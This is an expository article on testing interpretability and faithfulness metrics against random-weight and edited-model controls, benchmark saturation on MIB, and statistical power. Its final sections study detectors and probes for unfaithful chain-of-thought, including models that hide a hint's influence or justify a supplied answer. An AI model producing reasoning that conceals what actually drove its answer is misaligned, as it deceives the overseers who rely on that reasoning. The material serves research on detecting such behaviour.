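For each autoencoder, a language model wrote labels for 100 features, then used each label to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage had activated the feature. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the AUROC curves of the trained and random versions overlapped, and only the version with fresh noise scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider for the smaller models.

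Two features show how the random networks reached such scores. One was active on the fragment "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov". The other was active on "trainers", whether the word meant tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. The activity of both features is easy to predict, but it depends on spelling rather than meaning.

To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each feature's activity over tokens. A feature that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained model, entropy rose in later layers, and some features combined high entropy with a high label score. Features from the random networks stayed limited to one or a few tokens, a difference that the label scores did not capture.

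A short calculation shows how a random network can pass on the structure of its input. Suppose an input x combines a few active features z, each with its own direction in a matrix D, so that x = Dz. A layer with random weights W turns this into

Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The same few features are active and only their directions have changed, so an autoencoder can still find them. Real layers also contain non-linear steps, but Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that random networks can preserve or even increase this sparse structure. They did not establish which effect explains their main result.

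### What a good score on a random network means

A good score on a random network does not by itself refute an explanation method, because a random network also performs a computation, which an explanation can describe faithfully. If an untrained classifier reacts strongly to the word "script", a method that highlights "script" deserves a high score on a deletion test. Heap and colleagues note that the autoencoders in their own results might be faithfully capturing the simple computation of a random network.

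The two uses of random weights support different conclusions. Adebayo and colleagues compared the explanations of two networks. If two networks compute different things and a method explains them identically, at least one explanation is unfaithful. Heap and colleagues compared scores, and two different explanations can each deserve 0.9 for their own networks. Equal scores for a trained and a random network show only that the score is not evidence of anything the network learned in training. To set a floor on faithfulness, an evaluator could score the random network's explanation against the trained network, because that explanation contains no information about the trained weights.

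*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) draws the narrower conclusion for probes, which are simple models trained to read a property from a network's activations. The network it studies builds molecules step by step. A probe for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one, even though only the trained network could generate good molecules that chemists could make. The paper concludes that these probes can't detect what training achieved, so their scores shouldn't be cited as evidence that the network learned chemistry.

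Other methods do separate trained from random networks. Heap and colleagues cite earlier studies that found this separation in one-layer language models and chess models. In *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), a method for finding features in a model's raw activations scored 0.76 to 0.84 on three trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 on copies with random weights. The paper attributes the random copies' scores above 0.50 to similarities between input embeddings that persist even when the weights are random. It tested only one random copy of each model, so how much these scores vary between random copies is unknown.

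### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to track the task. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. With a 5% false-alarm rate, 1,000 tests on noise produce about 50 false alarms.

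*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has the same problem and a deeper one. It proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure error. They would then report the remaining error and its uncertainty, and test the result against explicit alternatives, such as a model with random weights, a model with one block of layers randomised, a model with randomly rotated activations, or a partly trained copy of the model.

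The test repeats the control B times and counts how often it does at least as well as the real explanation:

p = (1 + number of control scores at or above the real score) / (B + 1)

Comparing the real score with control scores is a standard permutation test if the evaluator shuffles the labels for each control. The p-value is one plus the number of controls that reach the real score, divided by one plus the total number of controls. The same formula works if each control uses new random weights instead. If none of 20 controls reaches the real score, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 99 controls, it is 0.01.

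The paper ran the test on BERT with 100 random copies. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of the trained model, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer, probably because random layers still pass on which words a review contains. The trained model's lead grew in later layers, so training may still have added something. Probes for parts of speech beat the random copies only in the middle layers.

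A third experiment tested how well the activations of Pythia-160M predict the latitude and longitude of places. The random copies kept the trained embeddings, so the test measured what the later layers add. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The last layers of the trained model did clearly better than the random ones.

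Testing many layers raises the same multiple-comparisons problem as the salmon study. With 12 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 46%. A Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold for p to about 0.0042. Reaching that threshold takes at least 239 controls, more than the 100 in these experiments.

Some researchers would rather judge explanations by their usefulness than by statistical tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts usefulness as a goal but argues that a test of usefulness also needs a baseline showing what an uninformative explanation would score. It exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses, from this requirement.

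### Rescaling the score

Once an evaluator has a floor and a ceiling, a raw score can be converted into a share of the available range:

rescaled score = (raw score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose an uninformative explanation scores 0.80 (the floor) and a perfect one scores 0.95 (the ceiling). An explanation with a raw score of 0.90 then has a normalized score of (0.90 − 0.80)/(0.95 − 0.80), or 0.67, so it is only two-thirds of the way from the floor to the ceiling.

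The choice of floor can greatly change a rescaled score. The trained autoencoder of Korznikov and colleagues scored 0.90 on a test where guessing gives 0.50. With guessing as the floor and 1 as the ceiling, the rescaled score is 0.80. If the floor is instead the 0.88 scored by their weaker control, the rescaled score is only 0.17. The second figure is too low, because that control had learned something, but the difference shows why a rescaled score means little unless the evaluator names the floor.

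The floor also varies between runs of the control. Suppose 99 label shuffles give scores with an average of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.03, and none reaches the explanation's score of 0.90. Then p is 0.01, but that doesn't show how large the explanation's advantage is. About 95% of such runs would fall between 0.74 and 0.86, so an evaluator who ran the control only once could have reported a rescaled score anywhere from 0.44 to 0.76. Averaging the 99 runs gives a standard error of 0.003, which narrows the range to between 0.65 and 0.68.

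### When several explanations fit equally well

An explanation that scores above the floor may not be the only one that fits the data. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model whose training data include men only as doctors and doctors only as men. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine "el" could represent "doctor" or "male", and both labels would get perfect scores on such data. Only the first would imply that the model infers gender from profession. Distinguishing between them requires sentences where only one of the concepts applies, such as sentences about female doctors.

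Statisticians call an explanation non-identifiable if the evidence can't single it out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example for circuits. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A test that replaces everything outside the circuit with zero gives a perfect score to A alone, to B alone and to both together. Forcing one component to 1 while X is 0 separates them:

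| | Ordinary output | Output with A forced to 1 | Output with B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | X | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | X | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | X | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with both | X | 1 | 1 |

Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help choose between A and B, which are equally small, and here it would also exclude the only circuit that passes every test. Adding interventions can only shrink the set of perfect explanations.

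This ambiguity also arises outside contrived examples. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, using networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, several interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network under interventions.

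Some researchers hold that a network implements one particular algorithm even when several explanations fit the evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* doesn't deny this, but points out that identifying the algorithm requires evidence that rules out the other explanations. Until such evidence exists, it recommends reporting all the explanations that fit. In a large network, redundant pathways may operate only on some inputs, so nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish between them.

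## Telling a solved benchmark from one that has stopped discriminating

Suppose a leaderboard listed the three circuits that got perfect scores on the small network with components A and B. It would be saturated, even though two of the circuits leave out half of the mechanism. The leaderboard would look the same if all three circuits had correctly named both components, so telling the two cases apart requires evidence from outside it.

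### Why scores can rise quickly

The table lists six possible reasons for high scores, and more than one can apply at once. Several examples come from MIB, the circuit benchmark, where a CMD of 0 is a perfect score.

| Reason | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The methods have improved | Averaging gradients over several steps cut CMD from 0.15 to 0.01 for Qwen 2.5 on IOI, and raised AUROC on a planted circuit from 0.73 to 0.81 | See whether the gain carries over to planted mechanisms |
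| The benchmark covers a few well-known mechanisms | Claude could list the heads of the published IOI circuit without seeing any experimental results | Add tasks and models that nobody has analysed |
| The input gives the answer away | A verbaliser and a baseline that saw only the text both averaged 0.64 | Run a method that has no access to the model |
| The grader is lenient | Young got acknowledgement rates of 97.3% and 53.9% from two graders on the same cases | Regrade the same explanations with a second grader and some human labels |
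| The metric resembles the method | EAP had a CMD of 0.03 on GPT-2 when its search used the same replacement as the score, and 0.29 when it used averages | Rescore the same explanations with a different intervention |
| Somebody optimised against the metric | A wrapper around the classifier raised the comprehensiveness of random highlights from 0.01 to 0.65 | Fix the model and all settings in advance, and keep a second metric secret |

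Most of these checks change one part of the evaluation and keep the rest fixed. If a second grader gives the same explanations lower scores, the change of grader caused the drop. If a baseline that sees only the text matches a verbaliser, a stricter grader may lower both scores, but it won't show that the verbaliser used any information from the activations.

Real progress should pass all the checks. The EAP variant in the first row of the table, which averages gradients with respect to activations, passes one of them. Another variant, which averages gradients with respect to the input, cut CMD almost as much, from 0.15 to 0.02, but its AUROC on the planted circuit was 0.71, slightly below plain EAP. On CMD alone, the two variants would have looked about equally successful. The AUROC differences are weak evidence, though, because there is only one planted circuit.

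*Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) makes the stronger claim, citing earlier work, that metrics which alter the input mainly compute how similar an explanation method is to the metric. That seems too strong as a general rule, since integrated gradients matched word-by-word masking on one of the masking tests described earlier. But it is a good reason to rescore with a different intervention before considering the benchmark solved.

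Optimisation can be less deliberate than building a wrapper. According to *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024), faithfulness metrics have at least three settings, and often more, that the evaluator has to choose. Three settings with two options each give eight versions of the metric. If the eight scores vary independently around the same average with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best will be about 2.8 points above that average. A team that reports only the best score gains those points without changing its explanations.

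### MIB at launch and in November 2025

Few faithfulness benchmarks have public leaderboards with results from more than one date. MIB has two sets of results. Mueller and colleagues published baselines with the benchmark in 2025, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reported the entries to a competition that November. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the importance scores of several existing methods. Another resampled the training data and dropped connections whose estimated effect kept switching between helpful and harmful. The third scored whole paths through the network instead of single connections.

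The table gives the best published score for each task that at least one team competed on. Lower CMD and higher CPR are better.

| Task and model | Best baseline, CMD | Best entry, CMD | Best baseline, CPR | Best entry, CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2.30 | 2.43 |
| IOI, Qwen 2.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.63 | 1.88 |
| IOI, Gemma 2 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 3.20 | 3.01 |
| IOI, Llama 3.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.08 | 2.39 |
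| Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| Object colours, Qwen 2.5 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 1.16 | 1.19 |
| Object colours, Gemma 2 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 1.71 | 1.70 |
| Object colours, Llama 3.1 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 1.87 | 1.22 |
| Easy science questions, Gemma 2 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1.70 | 1.63 |

The entries beat the best baseline on two of the nine tasks when measured by CMD, by 0.01 each time, and on five when measured by CPR, sometimes by a wide margin. Arad and colleagues describe the entries as better than or comparable to even the strongest baselines. That description fits most of the table, but not Llama on object colours, where the only entry had a CMD of 0.45. The path method also did badly outside its best case: its CMD on IOI was 0.02 for GPT-2 but 0.57 for Qwen.

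The benchmark looks close to saturated on IOI and arithmetic when measured by CMD, because several methods scored within 0.03 of perfect from the start. Random circuits did much worse, at about 0.7, so the metric doesn't give good scores to just any circuit. CPR still separates the methods, but its highest achievable score is unknown, so we can't tell how close it is to saturation. The published tables give no standard errors, so a reader can't tell whether a gap of 0.01 is more than noise.

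Near-zero CMD doesn't mean circuit finding is solved, either. On the planted circuit, where the right connections are known, the best baseline had an AUROC of 0.81. The exact method, which replaces one connection at a time, had the best CMD on GPT-2 but scored 0.28 on the planted circuit, worse than random circuits at 0.44. None of the competition entries has a published score in the planted-circuit column, the only one that compares a method's answer with a known answer.

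Mueller and colleagues had foreseen part of this problem. They deliberately chose both heavily studied tasks (IOI and arithmetic) and less studied ones (object colours and science questions). They warn that repeated work on the same tasks can produce gains on only a narrow set of inputs. The best baselines have lower CMD on the familiar tasks (0.00 to 0.03) than on the newer ones (0.04 to 0.18), but the familiar tasks may just be easier, and two sets of results aren't enough to tell.

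### When the summary hides the difference

MIB's other track tests how well methods find where a model stores a particular quantity, such as the letter of the answer it will give. The evaluator copies the value at the proposed location from a run on one prompt into a run on another, then checks whether the output changes as a simple algorithm predicts. As a baseline, Mueller and colleagues copied the entire activation, making no claim about which part matters.

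For Gemma on easy science questions, this baseline scored 100% in its best layer, while the best trained method, distributed alignment search, scored 94% in its best layer. Late in the network, the full activation at the last position already contains the answer, so copying all of it transfers the answer too. If only best-layer scores were reported, no method could beat the baseline. Averaging the same results over layers gives 88% for the trained method and 63% for the baseline.

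Two-digit addition showed the opposite. Mueller and colleagues looked for a variable that records whether to carry a one. On Gemma, all five methods averaged between 29% and 33%, which the paper describes as chance. Akhtar and colleagues would call this stagnation, because the methods score alike but far below perfect. The model may have no such variable, or may represent it in a form that linear methods can't isolate. The one team that later entered this track in the competition improved substantially on the baselines, using methods that included non-linear ones. That fits the second possibility, but a more flexible method can also learn part of the task by itself, so its gains should be checked with the random-weights control.

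### What a study of 60 benchmarks can and can't tell us

Akhtar and colleagues provide the closest thing to a systematic record of saturation. They collected benchmarks from 61 reports that large AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, added widely cited ones, and kept the 60 with clear scoring and recent results. These benchmarks test what language models can do in areas such as knowledge, coding and long documents, and are between 1 and 114 months old. The older ones were more often saturated.

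Akhtar and colleagues also found that keeping the test data private made little difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Expert-curated benchmarks took longer to saturate, but the paper warns that the groups it compared by how the data was constructed also differed in the age of their benchmarks.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) has since extended the same index to seven writing benchmarks. No comparable study seems to exist for faithfulness benchmarks. Two sets of MIB results a few months apart are too few to show a trend, and the studies that publish rates for the hint test use different hints and graders. There is good evidence that some faithfulness scores can be high for bad reasons, but none that faithfulness benchmarks as a group saturate faster than others.

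### How many cases a two-point gap needs

Suppose one method explains 96 of 100 cases correctly and another explains 98 of a separate 100. The standard error of the gap is

SE = √(0.96 × 0.04/100 + 0.98 × 0.02/100) = 0.024

The gap is 2 points with a standard error of 2.4, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.7 to 6.7 points. The second method could be slightly worse or a lot better. The test is too small for this result alone to show that the methods are equally good. If the true rates are 96% and 98%, a test of this size at the 5% level would detect the difference only about 13% of the time.

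To detect it 80% of the time, each method needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.96 × 0.04 + 0.98 × 0.02)/0.02² = 1,137

or about 1,100 cases. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection.

Benchmarks usually give every method the same cases, which can reduce the number of cases needed. A case that both methods get right, or both get wrong, doesn't help to rank them. McNemar's test therefore counts only the cases that exactly one method gets right, and checks whether they favour one method more than chance would explain. If the weaker method fails wherever the stronger one does, and on another 2% of cases, about 400 shared cases are enough. If the two methods fail on unrelated cases, using the same cases doesn't reduce the number needed, which is again about 1,100.

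With only 100 shared cases, this test can never find a significant difference between scores of 96 and 98. Its exact form needs at least six cases where one method succeeds and the other fails, even if all of them favour the same method, and here at most four can favour the better one. The private test set for MIB's object-colour task has only 50 questions, so each question is worth two percentage points of accuracy.

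These figures assume that cases are independent, but benchmark cases often aren't. MIB's arithmetic data express each sum in six wordings. If a test set contained all six and a method's successes on them had a correlation of 0.5, then 1,000 cases would give only as much precision as about 290 independent ones. Adding cases doesn't correct wrong reference answers either. With 10,000 cases per method the standard error falls to 0.24 points, but the top method may still lead only because it reproduces more of the mistakes.

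The saturation index doesn't replace this calculation. With 1,137 cases and a two-point gap between the first and fifth methods, the default version of the index is 0.79, which counts as high saturation, even though a test of that size would detect such a gap 80% of the time.

### Testing the metric against random explanations

A very precise score may still rank the wrong explanation higher. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, give an example with the film review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME's explanation ranked first of four on a metric that counts how many of the top words must be deleted to flip the model's prediction, but last on sufficiency.

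To find out which metrics deserve trust, they introduced diagnosticity. For two explanations u and v of the same output, the diagnosticity of a metric F is

D(F) = P(F prefers u to v | u is more faithful than v)

It is hard to find pairs in which we know that u is more faithful. Chan and colleagues took u from an established method, such as LIME, word deletion or gradients, and gave every word in v a random importance score. They built 8,000 pairs for each combination of three text datasets and two classifiers, BERT and a small convolutional network. The table shows how often each metric preferred the established method, averaged over the datasets.

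| Metric | BERT | Convolutional network | Average model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity: does confidence rise as more important words return? | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation between importance and the effect of deletion | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of words to delete before the verdict flips | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
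| Does deleting the top word flip the verdict? | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which give the best results and take little computation. The 8.1% in the last row reflects frequent ties rather than a tendency to rank random explanations higher. Deleting one word seldom changes the model's prediction, so both explanations usually score 0, and the calculation counts a tie as a failure. If a metric ties on 90% of pairs, ranks the better explanation higher on 8% and the worse one higher on 2%, its diagnosticity is 8%, but it is right on four out of five of the pairs that don't tie.

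The method depends on the assumption that random explanations are less faithful than those from established methods. Chan and colleagues prove that if each pair has a probability of at most ε of being the wrong way round, the estimate is off by at most ε. They presume that ε is small, because the established methods use the model and random scores don't. But Hooker and colleagues found that three popular methods did no better than random rankings on photographs, and nearly a third of the combinations in *ICE* showed no advantage over random highlights. Those studies used other models and tests, so they don't give a value of ε for BERT. If ε were 0.2, the true figure for comprehensiveness, estimated at 76.7%, could be anywhere from 57% to 97%.

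Word deletion also resembles comprehensiveness, so some of the 76.7% may reflect that similarity.

The more serious limitation for judging a saturated leaderboard is that random explanations are easy to beat. A metric that ranks a method's explanation above a random one three times out of four may be useless for choosing between two good methods, which is the choice that remains once the top scores are close together.

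Modest diagnosticity matters less when a benchmark averages over many cases. If a metric scores the better method higher on 60% of cases, and its errors are independent, a majority over 100 cases will favour that method about 97% of the time. The same metric would be a poor way to judge a single explanation, since it would be wrong 40% of the time. Averaging also doesn't help if the errors consistently favour one method, as they would if the metric resembled that method.

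Other researchers have tried to build pairs with more certain labels. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) makes bad explanations by showing the model that writes them only one of the inputs, but acknowledges that explanations written with all the inputs aren't guaranteed to be faithful either. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) tests four metrics on a transparent model whose correct explanation is known, as Chan and colleagues had suggested for future work. Shen and colleagues tested eleven ways of detecting unfaithful reasoning against their expert labels, although those labels record visible defects more reliably than causes.

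### Testing the metric on edited models

Random words don't make a believable written explanation, so metrics for written reasoning need a different kind of opponent. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, make models give the same answer for different reasons:

1. Ask "Is Rihanna a singer?"
2. Edit one copy of a model so that it treats Rihanna as a researcher, and another so that it treats her as a lawyer. Both should now answer "no".
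3. Write an explanation to match each edit.
4. Apply the metric to both explanations on the first copy. It should prefer the one that mentions "researcher".

A metric's causal diagnosticity is the share of pairs it gets right. Both explanations in a pair are fluent and support the answer given, so a metric can't succeed just by detecting nonsense. In the main experiments, the researchers made the edit by adding a new fact to the prompt, and wrote the explanations to fit. The tasks were fact-checking, analogies, counting objects in a category, and multi-step reasoning questions.

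The table shows the results for five metrics on three of the four tasks. Four of the metrics measure how much the model's confidence changes when the written reasoning is edited. The fifth, CC-SHAP, compares the input words that mattered for the answer with those that mattered for the explanation. Random guessing would score 0.50.

| Metric | Facts, Qwen 2.5 | Facts, Gemma 2 | Counting, Qwen 2.5 | Counting, Gemma 2 | Several steps, Qwen 2.5 | Several steps, Gemma 2 |
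|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Filler | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Inserted mistakes | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Paraphrase | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

Zaman and Srivastava conclude that no metric beats chance on every combination of task and model. Paraphrasing does score above 0.50 on all eight combinations, but only five of those scores differ significantly from chance, and the highest is 0.61. On the multi-step questions, no metric was significantly better than chance, although that task's 200 examples could be too few to detect a small advantage. Using larger Qwen models, up to 72 billion parameters, did not consistently improve the results.

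Two other metrics, which give only yes-or-no or similarly coarse scores, did far worse. One inserts a random word and checks whether the explanation mentions it, and it scored 0.000 everywhere. The formula again counts ties as failures, so if all the pairs were ties, giving half credit for each would raise that score to 0.50. On the facts task with Qwen, the yes-or-no version of early answering scored 0.03 and the continuous version scored 0.75. Zaman and Srivastava take such gaps as evidence that continuous metrics are more diagnostic. Continuous scores carry more information, but without the number of ties we can't tell how much of the gap is due to the counting rule.

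A failed edit would make the reference answer wrong. To check for this, Zaman and Srivastava measured whether the edited model assigned a higher probability to the explanation that was meant to be faithful. It nearly always did on the facts task, but less than half the time on analogies, probably because the model already had strong information about real capital cities. The table above therefore leaves out analogies. CC-SHAP scored 0.94 on that task with Gemma and 0.32 with Qwen, but neither score is very informative if the edits failed.

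They also repeated the tests with MEMIT, a technique that changes the model's weights instead of its prompt. The results for the metrics correlated with the original ones at 0.90 to 0.96. Some of that agreement comes from the two coarse metrics, which score near zero under both techniques. The order of the other metrics did change.

The facts task offers the strongest evidence because its edits are reliable, and its results for filler are the most worrying. Replacing the reasoning with dots picked out the faithful explanation 82% of the time on Qwen but only 28% of the time on Gemma. A benchmark built on that metric would mostly rank these explanations correctly for Qwen and backwards for Gemma. Zaman and Srivastava suspect that the models react differently to unfamiliar text, a problem that also affects tests that delete words.

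## Finding the failures behind a high average

Suppose one method gets 99% of 960 ordinary cases right and none of 40 rare ones, while another gets 95% of both kinds right. Both average 95%, so the averages don't show that only the second method is useful to an auditor looking for rare hidden influences. Raising the first method's accuracy on ordinary cases to 100% would lift its average to 96% but still leave every rare case wrong.

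### Splitting the cases by right and wrong answers

Angdembay and colleagues found a similar problem in the detection of unfaithful written reasoning. They tested detectors against the expert labels in FaithCoT-Bench. In the release they used, 233 of the 340 unfaithful traces (69%) have wrong answers, compared with 281 of the 963 faithful ones (29%). A rule that flags every wrong answer is therefore a fairly good detector of unfaithfulness, although it ignores the reasoning completely. For a yes-or-no rule, AUROC is one half plus half the difference between the two rates:

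0.5 + (0.685 − 0.292)/2 = 0.70

Nobody could use this rule in practice without the answer key, but it makes a good baseline. On the 633 traces for which every metric was available, it scored 0.696. Angdembay and colleagues compared it with four kinds of metric:

- Step removal deletes one step at a time and measures how much the probability of the model's answer changes.
- Prefix instability measures how much the answer probabilities shift as each new step arrives.
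- Step support counts the steps that don't follow from the question and the earlier steps, according to a small language model.
- Dependency structure maps which earlier steps each step relies on, and measures features such as the longest look-back.

The best of these, step removal, scored 0.651, and only after the researchers had reversed its direction. It scored lower than the wrong-answer rule, but the difference could be due to chance (95% interval −0.006 to 0.098). Only an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, clearly beat the rule. It read the question and the reasoning, but not the correct answer, and gave each trace a suspicion score from 0 to 100. Its AUROC over all 1,303 traces was 0.782, compared with 0.703 for the rule.

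AUROC compares pairs of traces, one faithful and one unfaithful, and counting these pairs shows how much a detector can raise its score by spotting wrong answers. In 49% of pairs, the unfaithful trace has a wrong answer and the faithful one has a right answer, so a detector of wrong answers ranks them correctly. It ranks the 9% with the opposite combination incorrectly and ties on the remaining 42%, where both answers are right or both are wrong. Those 42% test whether a detector does more than spot wrong answers. The table gives the AUROC for all traces and within each group.

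| Signal | All traces | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step removal, reversed | 0.651 | 0.530 | 0.667 |
| Prefix instability, reversed | 0.626 | 0.481 | 0.659 |
| Number of unsupported steps | 0.569 | 0.541 | 0.626 |
| Longest look-back | 0.543 | 0.493 | 0.562 |
| Number of steps in the trace | 0.575 | 0.547 | 0.622 |
| AI judge | 0.782 | 0.679 | 0.830 |

On wrong answers, no metric did detectably better than chance. The AUROC intervals reach about 0.61, so the metrics may have an effect too weak to detect in a sample this size. On right answers, three metrics beat chance, but one of them, the number of unsupported steps, mostly reflects the length of the trace. When Angdembay and colleagues divided that number by the total number of steps, its AUROC on right answers fell to 0.528.

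The judge still worked on wrong answers but much less well. Its row covers all 1,303 traces; on the smaller set, it scored 0.635 on wrong answers and 0.832 on right ones. Part of the drop comes from the mix of subjects. Difficult biology questions make up 29% of the traces with wrong answers but only 1.5% of those with right answers. Comparing within each subject reduces the drop from 0.152 to 0.109. The judge's scores also vary widely between subjects:

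| Subject | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.880 | 0.905 |
| Biology | 0.636 | 0.714 |
| Logic | 0.624 | 0.799 |
| Factual questions | 0.604 | 0.724 |

The overall score of 0.782 includes a group in which the judge scored only 0.604. The biology score of 0.714 is based on about 12 traces, so it is very weak evidence.

These results depend on labels from experts who may have seen whether each answer was correct. Angdembay and colleagues reply that the pattern holds with a separate yes-or-no label. But the same experts gave that label, so using it wouldn't remove any bias they had. The size of the effect also depends on which release of the labels is used. With the counts that Shen and colleagues originally published, the wrong-answer rule would have an AUROC of about 0.64 instead of 0.70. The older labels are no longer public, so nobody can recompute the other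 scores with them.

### Why the step-removal metric runs backwards

For a trace with T steps, the step-removal score is the average change in the probability of the model's answer:

score = (1/T) × Σ |P(answer | all steps) − P(answer | all steps except step i)|

Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.9 with all three steps, and 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 when each step is removed in turn. The score is the average drop, (0.1 + 0 + 0.2)/3, or 0.1. Under this metric, a higher score counts as a sign of faithfulness because the answer depends more on the written steps.

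Against the human labels, its AUROC in this direction was 0.349, so it scored the unfaithful trace higher in about 65% of pairs. Among traces with right answers, the faithful ones averaged 0.230, the lowest of any group, and the unfaithful ones averaged 0.405, the highest. The two groups with wrong answers averaged 0.371 and 0.397. The reversal was strongest on right answers, where the AUROC was 0.333. On wrong answers it was 0.470, which is compatible with chance.

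Angdembay and colleagues argue that the metric measures how tightly the answer is tied to the text. If a model solved the problem, it can work out a missing step again, so deleting the step changes little, but a model that wrote a justification for an answer it couldn't have reached by itself can't recover the step. This fits Lanham and colleagues' earlier finding that editing the reasoning mattered least on questions the model could answer without it.

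Another possible explanation is that deleting a step does more damage to a text that already has gaps, since the experts' most common sign of unfaithfulness was a skipped step. To test their own explanation without human labels, Angdembay and colleagues used traces in which a hint had apparently changed the answer. The metric again scored unfaithful traces above faithful ones more often than not, with an AUROC of 0.389 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.251 for Qwen 2.5 7B. But they took their faithful examples from problems the models had solved without a hint, where deleting a step should matter least. They accept that the result supports their explanation more than it provides independent evidence against the metric.

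Reversing the metric permanently would be risky. The researchers chose the reversed direction after seeing the labels, and the effect differed in size between the two models on the benchmark, with AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.29 in the intended direction. In Zaman and Srivastava's tests, the filler metric mostly ranked explanations correctly for Qwen and backwards for Gemma. Using the step-removal score as a reference answer for other detectors is no safer. One signal had a 0.87 correlation with that score but predicted the human labels no better than chance.

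### Training detectors on constructed cases

Detectors can also use a model's activations. Angdembay and colleagues trained probes on the human-labelled traces and found some information that the metrics had missed. On wrong answers, a probe for Llama reached an AUROC of 0.67, but Qwen's 0.55 could easily be due to chance. Probes trained on wrong answers didn't detectably transfer to right ones, or vice versa.

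With only 340 unfaithful traces, and fewer for each model, researchers who want to train a detector usually have to construct more. Angdembay and colleagues compared two ways of doing so:

- For instructed cases, they gave the model a mathematics problem with its correct answer and told it to write a convincing derivation. The faithful examples were correct solutions that the same model had written without being given the answer.
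- For hint-induced cases, they took problems the model had got wrong and asked again with a hint such as "I think the answer is B", where B was correct. They kept traces in which the model switched to B without mentioning the hint.

Probes could tell instructed cases from genuine solutions in all seven models tested. But on the human-labelled traces, Llama's probe had an average AUROC across layers of 0.431 on wrong answers and 0.557 on right ones, neither significantly above chance. Qwen's probe did no better on right answers, at 0.517. A detector can therefore do well on a test of instructed unfaithfulness and still be of little use on the cases that experts flagged.

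Llama's hint-trained probe carried over to wrong answers, with an average AUROC of 0.616 and a p-value of 0.034 after correction for two tests. A probe that saw only the questions scored 0.413 on the same traces, so differences in question difficulty probably don't explain the result. Qwen's probe, trained on the same kind of mathematics problem, failed with 0.484. With hints on logic questions, Qwen's probe reached 0.553 and Llama's failed. Angdembay and colleagues treat the logic results as exploratory.

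The hint-induced labels are also uncertain. When the researchers asked Llama the same problems again without a hint, it solved 59% of them, so many of the switches could have happened without the hint. Only 47 of its 185 hint-induced cases came from problems it failed on two further attempts. The average transfer score for those 47 cases was nearly the same, at 0.596, but was no longer significant.

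The positive result therefore rests mainly on one 8-billion-parameter model and one benchmark. It is a good reason to check constructed training data against labelled cases, but it doesn't show that hints generally produce the right kind of data. The failure of the instructed cases is also inconclusive because the labelled groups are small; Llama, for example, has only 26 unfaithful traces with right answers.

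### Circuits that fail on other prompts

Circuits can fail in the same way when the prompts change. In the entity-binding task, a model reads a list such as "The medicine is in box D, the rose is in box C" and must name what is in one box. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* used lists of eight boxes. For Qwen 2.5, a circuit found on questions about the first box had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A circuit of the same size found on eighth-box questions scored 0.93 on them, so a circuit that small can explain eighth-box questions. If 95% of a test set asked about the first box and 5% about the eighth, the first-box circuit's average faithfulness would be 0.90.

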